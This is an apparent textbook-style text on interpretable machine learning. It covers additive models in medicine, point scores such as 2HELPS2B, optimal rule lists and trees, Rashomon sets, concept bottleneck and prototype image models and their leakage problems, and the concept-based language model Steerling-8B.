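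In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise interactions, the design behind EBMs, to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because they too get care earlier. These patterns, which justified the researchers' earlier worry, had gone unnoticed in the 1990s because the old rule-based system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, according to AAAS's talk summary *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

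The readable model lost no accuracy here. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same dataset, so they performed roughly as well as the readable model.

A doctor can delete the asthma term or change its value. Changing −0.4 to +0.4 in the invented example would raise the patient's risk to 33%. But the old records give little evidence for the right value, because they contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care. The edited model may score slightly worse on test data from the same hospitals, since that data contains the same misleading pattern.

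### Point-scoring systems and 2HELPS2B

A point-scoring system is an additive model that people can use without a computer. It has only a few terms, each worth a small whole number of points. Doctors have designed hundreds of such scores by hand, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM learns them from data. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release:

| Item | Points |
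|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The risk is $1/(1+e^{1-\text{score}})$, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, has 2 points and a risk of 73%.

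RiskSLIM looks for the whole-number points $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \lambda\,\|b\|_0,$$

where $s_i$ is the log-odds for person $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't, and $\|b\|_0$ is the number of items with non-zero points. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter score.

RiskSLIM searches over whole-number weights because rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, though easier, often gives inaccurate scores. For example, if four risk factors each have a weight of 0.4, rounding sets all four weights to zero, although a person with all four factors has about five times the odds of a person with none. RiskSLIM calculates the lowest loss that any score in a large group could reach, and discards the group if that loss is higher than the loss of the best score found so far.

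RiskSLIM also produced 2HELPS2B, a score that doctors use to estimate the risk of seizures in critically ill patients. Many of these seizures cause no convulsions, so doctors need electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* cites a review of more than 20,000 critically ill adults, in which continuous EEG found non-convulsive seizures in 17.9%. But continuous monitoring is expensive, and *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* warns that monitoring some patients for a long time may leave others unmonitored.

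The score covers previous seizures and five patterns in an initial EEG. Brief bursts of fast rhythmic activity count for two points, and each of the other five items counts for one. A score of 0 means a seizure risk of about 5%, 1 means about 12%, and 2 means about 27%. Doctors can use the score to decide how long to monitor each patient.

*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units Using the 2HELPS2B Score* cites several studies that validated the score in patients with critical illness or acute brain injury. These studies are good evidence that the score predicts seizures, but not that using it saves lives. In a Swiss trial with 364 patients, continuous EEG detected more seizures and other abnormal activity than two 20-minute recordings, but death rates after six months were similar. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery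 of Consciousness* has since related the score to survival and recovery. Doctors would need separate validation before using it to predict those outcomes, because the algorithm fitted its points to predict seizures.

### Optimal trees and rule lists

A decision tree asks a series of questions, with each answer leading to the next question or to a prediction. A rule list is a simpler version in which the first matching rule gives the prediction. An algorithm called CORELS learned this one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

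1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list had similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS. That is a good reason not to pay for a secret model, but a weak test of whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Experts designed COMPAS rather than training it with machine learning, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Being readable also doesn't make the list fair. It treats 19-year-old men and women with the same record differently, though everyone can at least see this and argue about it.

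Traditional tree-building methods are greedy, meaning that they pick the best first question, then the best next question, and never go back. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open. Neither valve predicts failure by itself, so a greedy method sees no reason to ask about either of them, although asking about both would give perfect predictions. Optimal methods compare whole trees or lists and minimise

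$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{size}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding.

Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards large groups of them at once. Suppose the best list so far has an objective value of 0.25, and another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 24% of the training cases. With the 0.02 penalty for two rules, every list that begins this way has an objective value of at least 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, so the program can discard them all. On the Broward County data, CORELS found the best list in under a minute and proved that no other list had a lower objective value.

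GOSDT does the same for trees with yes-or-no questions. Its trees are optimal only for the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and the questions the developer provides. If the only age cut-offs are 20 and 40, no tree can split at 25. The search also takes time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

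### Choosing from the Rashomon set

Many different models are often nearly as accurate as the best one. Together they make up the Rashomon set,

$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the kind of model under consideration, $L$ is the loss, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is the loss of accuracy the developer will accept. If the best tree is wrong in 10% of cases and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 11%. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

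*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, found that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data. The company could therefore have used only 27 characteristics without reducing test performance.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that noisy data tends to produce large Rashomon sets, and that simple, accurate models tend to exist when these sets are large. This makes sense because added complexity can do little to improve predictions when much of the outcome is random. But it is only a tendency, so developers still have to look for a simple model and test it.

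When many good models are available, a developer can choose one that treats groups more equally, leaves out a feature that is expensive to collect, or has curves that doctors find plausible. *VAR* (2025) mentions two tools for this, TimberTrek for trees and GamChanger for additive models. There is less guidance on which model to show people. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes additive models that differ substantially in structure but perform similarly, and says that how to choose between them is largely unexplored.

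A large Rashomon set also makes individual decisions somewhat arbitrary. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20%, so one model might refuse a loan that an equally good model would approve. The set also limits what people can learn from a single model, because a feature that matters a lot in one model may be absent from another. A feature's importance should therefore be checked across the set.

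### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets, with at least 500 and at most 250,000 training rows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on how often one model beats another. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a 400-point lead means that a model should win about 10 times out of 11. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give a much newer version of the ratings:

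| Datasets | EBM | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Highest-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 51 | 1,292 | 1,532 | 1,569 (RealMLP, a neural network) |
| 2026, 38 for classification | 1,302 | 1,416 | 1,929 (LimiX-2, a foundation model) |
| 2026, 13 for predicting numbers | 1,150 | 1,515 | 2,395 (Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model) |

The EBM, LightGBM and RealMLP figures are for tuned, ensembled versions. Ratings can't be compared across rows, but the gaps between ratings within a row can. These gaps imply that an EBM would beat LightGBM on about 20% of datasets in 2025, and in 2026 on about 34% for classification and 11% for predicting numbers. The 11% figure is the least certain because it comes from only 13 datasets.

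Elo ratings are based on wins, so a model can have a much lower rating and still be only slightly less accurate. On the 2026 classification datasets, the best method's error was on average 22% lower than the EBM's and 19% lower than LightGBM's, so the EBM was not far behind boosted trees, and both were well behind the best models. Tuning also affects the ratings. With default settings in 2025, the EBM was rated 1,202, almost the same as LightGBM at 1,206 and XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, at 1,229.

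A tabular foundation model is pretrained on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic. It then uses the labelled rows of a new table to make predictions without further training. These models weaken Rudin's claim that the choice of method makes little difference for structured data, which was easier to defend in 2018. They don't refute it completely, because the TabArena benchmark doesn't include improving the features after studying a model, a step from which Rudin expects interpretable models to gain most.

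Other comparisons are more favorable to EBMs. Billa and colleagues tested only interpretable models, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. In classification, EBMs had only a slight advantage, and most methods' results overlapped. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM beat XGBoost on the datasets tested, using four feature pairs selected with the help of a foundation model. An opaque model can therefore help developers build a better interpretable one. Comparisons can also be unfair to EBMs. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) turned off feature pairs to save computing time and acknowledges that this may understate the EBM's performance.

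Averages reveal little about any one dataset, so the best approach is to measure directly how much performance an interpretable model loses on the dataset at hand. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a small tree, then trying an additive model and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. Today the last step should include a tabular foundation model, or the developer may underestimate the loss.

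### How readable models mislead

When features are correlated, a model can split an effect between them. Suppose a table contains two copies of a column whose true effect is 1.0. If an EBM takes steps of 10%, the first copy gets 0.1, the second gets 10% of the remaining 0.9, and so on. The copies end up with about 0.53 and 0.47, so each looks about half as important as the column really is. Deleting one curve leaves about half the effect in place, and retraining without that copy moves the whole effect to the other. Deleting the curve for a sensitive feature may therefore leave much of its influence in the model.

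Caruana and colleagues' second model shows this with real data. It predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave one patient a risk of 93%. The four largest terms in that prediction were the number of hospital stays ever and in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. They contributed 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21, but they largely describe one fact, that the patient is often in hospital. Adding them together shows the effect of that fact more accurately than ranking them separately.

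This model also has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues sort them by their contribution for each patient and show the top six. For the same patient, those six add up to 1.49, but the patient's log-odds are nearly 5 above average. The display therefore leaves out about 70% of the difference. They say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but that is still a lot for a doctor to read. Only user studies can show whether the display helps. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven things at once. A point score stays within that limit but may be less accurate.

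A curve shows how a model's prediction changes with a feature, which is easy to mistake for cause and effect. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance or activity, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they can't rule out chance or the influence of other features. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so that part of the heart-rate curve isn't based on any data. For 91% of patients the rate was recorded as zero, which meant that it was normal or that nobody had measured it.

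Another patient in the readmission study had a high predicted risk largely because of high doses of cancer drugs. Reducing the doses would lower the predicted risk, but it could easily make the patient sicker. Even with an interpretable model, a hospital needs a trial or a careful causal analysis to find out what a treatment does.

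## Building image classifiers that use concepts and examples

The same pixel may show a wing in one photo and sky in the next, whereas a column in a table has a fixed meaning. Interpretable image classifiers therefore have to turn pixels into something people can recognise. A concept bottleneck model predicts named properties, such as wing colour, and uses them to choose a label. A prototype network compares parts of the image with parts of training images. Both designs start with an opaque network, so developers have to test whether its outputs mean what they appear to mean.

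### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a model with two parts. A concept predictor $g$ gives the image $x$ a score for each named concept, and a label predictor $f$ computes the label from those scores alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

Each training image needs a label for every concept as well as a final label. The concept loss $L_C$ measures errors in the concepts, and the task loss $L_Y$ measures errors in the final label. There are three ways to train the model:

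1. Independent training fits $g$ to the images and their true concepts, and separately fits $f$ to the true concepts and final labels.
2. Sequential training fits $g$ first, then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts, so $f$ can adapt to mistakes in $g$.
3. Joint training fits both at once by minimising $L_Y + \lambda L_C$. With a small $\lambda$, the concepts can drift from their names if that improves the final label.

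Suppose a model has to tell downy woodpeckers from hairy woodpeckers, which look alike but have longer bills. In this invented example, $f$ multiplies each concept score by a weight for each species and adds a constant:

| | Predicted value | Downy | Hairy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White back | 0.9 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Long bill | 0.2 | −2 × 0.2 = −0.4 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Constant | | 1.0 | −1.0 |
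| Total | | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The model gives the downy woodpecker a probability of 77%. A birdwatcher sees that the bill is long and changes the model's score for that concept from 0.2 to 1. The totals become 0.8 for downy and 2.8 for hairy, so the label changes to hairy woodpecker, with a probability of 88%. Researchers call such a correction a concept intervention.

### The original results

Koh and colleagues tested the design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. An ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of the birds, joint training 19.9%, and the other two methods about 24%. On knee X-rays graded for arthritis from 0 to 3, joint training had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441.

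Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, the independently trained model did best because its label predictor had learned from true concepts. But a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ became slightly worse when its concepts were corrected.

These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from people using the model. For CUB, Koh and colleagues had also used majority votes to give every bird of a species the same concepts. They acknowledge that this makes the bird results optimistic, because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species vary.

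Using concepts also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. When each species had its own kind of background in training and a different one in testing, the ordinary network's error was 62.7% and the joint model's was 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so that concept appears against many backgrounds during training.

### What newer tests show

Of 123 papers on concept bottleneck models since 2020, 72 used CUB, a dataset whose concept labels contain errors and gaps. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, therefore built artificial tasks with known concepts. In one, a model sorts pictures of robots into two types by their body parts. An ordinary network was 88% accurate. A concept bottleneck model with exactly the right concepts was 84.5% accurate by itself and 91.8% accurate after at most one perfect correction per robot.

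Accuracy was 77.6% with the concepts that people would probably list after seeing a sample of robots. Correcting every concept raised it to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network's accuracy. The sample contained only six of the ten foot shapes, and correcting the listed concepts doesn't add missing ones.

The corrections also have to be good. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised the first model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% with at most one correction per robot, but only to 86.0% when correcting everything. A language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections slightly lowered accuracy. Its errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

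The design did much better at checking Sudoku grids, where the concepts are the 27 rows, columns and blocks, all of which must be valid for the grid to be valid. The models could leave uncertain grids to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The concept bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the grids without help, while the ordinary network handled 2.6%. Few real tasks follow such a clean rule, but checking whether a form is complete might.

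### How concepts leak information

Leakage, the extra information hidden in a concept score, can occur even when every concept prediction is correct. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only the concepts "4" and "5", on data with no 4s or 5s. The correct value for both concepts is always zero, so the concepts should be useless. But the network could give even digits a score of 0.02 for "4" and odd digits 0.01. Both scores mean "no", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the label predictor can use the difference between them to tell even digits from odd ones.

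*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the label. Models that used continuous scores were highly accurate, but rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance.

Leakage matters most when someone acts on the explanation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. The model's score for tumour grade might also encode information about spread, so a doctor who corrected the grade would change that information too.

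To measure leakage from the label into concept $i$, they compute

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $I(\hat{c}_i, y)$ is how much of it the predicted score removes. $I(c_i, y)$ is the same quantity for the true concept. In the digit example, the true concept removes none of the uncertainty. If the predicted score determines whether the digit is odd, it removes all the uncertainty, and CTL is 1. A companion measure similarly quantifies leakage between concepts.

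Measuring ordinary accuracy may not reveal the problem. In one comparison, two models predicted both concepts and labels perfectly. When given the true concepts, one was as accurate as a label predictor trained on them, but the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, its correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so it is informative but can't replace testing models directly with corrected concepts.

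### Remedies and what they give up

The simplest remedy is to increase $\lambda$. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and that values above about 10 can interfere with learning the task. A stricter remedy is to train the two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no. The label predictor is then trained only on true concepts, so it can't learn to use hidden information. This stricter remedy reduces accuracy, especially when the list of concepts is incomplete.

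A concept embedding model replaces each score with a list of numbers. For concept $i$, it computes one list for "present", $v_i^+$, and one for "absent", $v_i^-$, and mixes them according to the predicted probability $p_i$:

$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-.$$

A person corrects the concept by setting $p_i$ to 1 or 0. Training includes random corrections so that the model learns to respond to them. But both lists come from the image and can contain much more than the concept, even after a correction. Parisini and colleagues argue that the design favours accuracy over interpretability, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that it may amplify leakage. Good results after corrections are weak evidence against leakage, because embedding models with more leakage can respond better to them.

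A side channel instead gives the label predictor extra, unnamed numbers from the image. This keeps the concept scores simple but leaves part of each prediction unexplained. Corrections to the concept scores may also stop working, because the unnamed numbers can duplicate the concepts. Gao and colleagues describe the same design in language models.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. It proposes an extra loss, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value. With only 22 concepts for CUB, a model with 500 unnamed numbers, trained with this loss, was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck. The model also responded well to corrections.

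On average, about 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in both models. This is good evidence that the named concepts matter in the model with the side channel, but it doesn't show how much of a prediction they account for, since hundreds of small weights on unnamed numbers can add up to a large effect.

The extra loss covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, and few users will check 50 of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested bird models with side channels and 50 concepts in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. One possible reason is double counting. If the unnamed numbers already make up for a wing colour that the model often misses, correcting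 the wing colour may push the prediction towards another species with the same wings.

They added another penalty,

$$\max(0,\; \ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}),$$

which applies whenever one more correction raises the loss $\ell$. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. This is a clear improvement for almost no loss of accuracy, but half the orders still made the model worse at some point.

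### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling 100 concepts takes about 100 times as much work as labelling one, so developers increasingly automate the labelling instead of doing it by hand. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model such as CLIP, which embeds images and text together, scores how well each image matches each one. However, a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

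Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on the robots. The table gives the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model before and after they replaced every uncertain concept with its true value:

| Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The right concepts, correctly labelled | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list, correctly labelled | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
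| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With all three automated concept sets, giving the model the correct answers lowered its accuracy. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded the model's own scores to yes or no, which changed none of its answers. The models had therefore been relying on information in the exact scores that the concept names don't describe. Accuracy also fell on two real datasets, so the effect is not limited to fictional robots, which may be unusually hard for CLIP.

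*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an odd example of hidden information, in which a model supports the label "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Automated concepts are still a useful first draft of the list, but people should check the scores on a sample of images before reading them as explanations. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) proposes tying each concept to visible image parts, so people can see what it responds to.

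### This looks like that

Prototype networks don't need concept labels at all. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird as follows:

1. A neural network turns the photo into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each represented by a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with its prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photo.
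3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, wherever in the photo it occurs.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

For a patch $z$ and a prototype $p$, the similarity is

$$s = \log\frac{\|z-p\|^2 + 1}{\|z-p\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of that species' head and 4.392 to one of its wing. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.9 to the species' score.

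Training first pulls patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that people can see it. Finally, it adjusts the weights, mostly removing those that count a match with one species as evidence against another.

ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and sometimes slightly more accurate. Combining three ProtoPNet models gave 84.8% accuracy on cropped bird photos. The combined model still adds up similarities to prototypes, but a reader has three times as many to look through.

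### When similar patches don't look similar

ProtoPNet does use the similarities to compute its prediction, but it measures them between lists of numbers, and two patches with similar lists may look nothing alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for people to notice and made ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. In a test on 200 correctly classified photos, they moved at least one of the five strongest matches to another part of the photo in 99.5% of cases for one network and 93.0% for another.

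Somebody has to design that noise, so it mainly matters where people might try to deceive the model. Their second experiment is closer to an everyday problem. They trained ProtoPNet after heavily JPEG-compressing the photos of half the species, as might happen if photos came from different sources. One network was 80.2% accurate on test photos compressed in the same pattern but only 44.8% accurate on the originals. It had learned to use the compression, but its explanations still pointed to heads and wings.

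Training on deliberately disturbed images reduced the success of the first attack from 99.5% to 34.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photos from 75.8% to 56.3%. The compression problem was easier to fix. Compressing a random half of the photos from every species during training raised accuracy on the originals to 76.3%, although some unexpected changes in similarity remained.

Even without such problems, a highlighted wing doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture produced the match. *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing one property at a time and checking whether the prototype still matches, or learning separate prototypes for each property. A prototype may also respond to several things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split such prototypes, but its accuracy on artificial birds fell as the number of splits increased.

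### Checks before trusting either design

A developer can run these checks on a concept bottleneck model:

1. Measure the accuracy of each concept separately. The robot models recognised knees no better than chance, which a good average can hide.
2. Round the model's own concept scores to yes or no. A large drop in accuracy suggests leakage.
3. Try to predict the label from concepts that should be irrelevant to it. If the predicted scores do better than the true concepts, they are leaking.
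4. Correct a few concepts at a time in the order users are likely to choose, including some mistakes. Compare the result with an ordinary network's accuracy.
5. If there is a side channel, shuffle its numbers between images to see how much the predictions depend on it.
6. Repeat the fourth check after editing any weights. When Skirzyński and colleagues set the weight for knees to zero, accuracy before corrections rose, but the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

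Prototype networks need different checks:

1. Look at several of the closest training patches for each prototype. One patch can suggest a meaning that the others don't share.
2. Change the colour or texture of a matched part, and save the same photo with different compression.
3. Change the pixels outside the highlighted area. *ProtoQuant* (2026) measures whether this moves the match, lowers its similarity, changes its rank or alters the model's accuracy. If it does, the highlight leaves out part of what the model used.
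4. Use the same kind of display when comparing models. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found that showing ProtoPNet's matches as boxes instead of heat maps significantly changed its benchmark scores.

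## Building language models that predict through named concepts

A language model has to write about almost anything, so it needs tens of thousands of named concepts, while the bird classifiers needed about a hundred. Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has 33,732, nearly all from the Atlas concept library. Its release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any word it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data.

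### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues, who built the model, call a language model inherently interpretable if its training makes its explanations meet five conditions:

1. Nativeness: the quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts how the output will change when someone edits those quantities.
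3. Validity: the edits produce states of a kind that the model met during training.
4. Interpretation: the description of each quantity matches what the quantity encodes.
5. Coverage: the quantities account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Agreement has a precise form,

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell_y$ is the measured change in the logit of token $y$, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change that the explanation predicts, and $\xi$ is the error the developer will accept.

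A model can meet nativeness, agreement and validity and still mislead people through leakage, which breaks the interpretation condition.

The developer chooses both the error $\xi$ and the coverage threshold, so the label "inherently interpretable" means little without those numbers. The definition also applies only to the quantities in the explanation. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole network.

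### How Steerling-8B chooses a word

The backbone is a transformer with 32 layers. For each position in the text it produces a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. An ordinary model would turn $h$ straight into logits, but Steerling-8B first passes it through a concept layer, which estimates how active each concept is on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides the named concepts, there are 101,196 unnamed ones that the model learns without labels. Each concept has a direction of its own, and the layer writes $h$ as a sum:

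$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and direction of named concept $i$, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for unnamed concept $j$. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit for token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

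In an invented example, the word "goalkeeper" has a logit of 5.0. The concept "football" has an activation of 0.8, and its direction multiplied by the word's list $W_y$ gives 3.0, so it contributes 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 to the logit. "Sports injuries" contributes 1.1, and the unexplained remainder (the unnamed concepts and the residual) contributes 1.5. Removing "football" lowers the logit to 2.6. If the only other candidate is "nurse", with a logit of 4.0 that doesn't depend on "football", the probability of "goalkeeper" falls from 73% to 20%.

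The final model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position. That is still up to 160 terms for one word, so Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a passage and shows the largest.

Because the residual contains everything the concepts miss, the parts always add up to the original $h$, so in normal use the concept layer passes $h$ on unchanged. Removing "football" changes the logit only if the program keeps the residual's old value. If the program recomputed the residual after the edit, the residual would make up the missing 2.4 and the logit would stay at 5.0.

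The sum would therefore be exact even with a random set of directions, because the residual is whatever is left after subtracting them from $h$. The explanation is informative only if the residual is small and the names are right, and both depend on training.

### Masking and the extra losses

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the words with a mask token, and the model learns to fill them in. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills in the one it is most confident about, and repeats this until the block is full. It then moves to the next block.

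Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly to meet the validity condition. Measuring how much a word in the prompt matters requires comparing the output with and without it. An ordinary language model is not trained to represent a missing word, so its response to a blank may reveal little. Steerling-8B was trained with masks throughout, and a mask marks a position with no information.

Their method doesn't fully take advantage of this. It moves a word's embedding from the mask to the real word in small steps and adds up the slopes of the logit along the way. The embeddings in between are blends of a mask and a word, which never occur in training.

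Three losses shape the concept layer, in addition to the loss for predicting masked words. The concept loss compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. These labels apply to whole passages, so training combines the activations $k_t$ at the masked positions of a passage into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t).$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is 0.93, so a high activation at one position is enough to make the result high. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the correct named ones, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts so that the unnamed concepts don't duplicate the named ones.

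Training also randomly drops the residual, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training often replaces the predicted named concepts with the correct labels. The share replaced falls from 100% to 50% during pretraining and to zero in a later stage, because no labels are available when people use the model.

Removing the residual altogether would force every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, but they kept the residual because the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

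### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues measured how a concept layer affects performance by training next-token and diffusion models of many sizes with and without one. For each compute budget, they estimated the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve to the results. For next-token models, ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 15% with the concept layer and 13% without it.

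The number of concepts is the same at every model size, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases, which makes the curve steeper. The steeper curve therefore doesn't mean that concepts help a model learn.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that making a model interpretable reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. Their results show no sign that the reduction grows, but they have less evidence across scales than their phrase "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The compute budgets they list for these experiments differ by a factor of about 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of them. The curve fitted to the smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse at 2.72.

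The benchmark results compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models of similar size, all from 2023 to early 2025:

| Model | Base model, average of seven tests | After instruction tuning, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
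| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base Steerling-8B model scored about 10% below the average of its peers, a respectable result given that they used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. It beat the two oldest models but was 8 to 16 points behind the other four. After instruction tuning, it was about 26% below the average.

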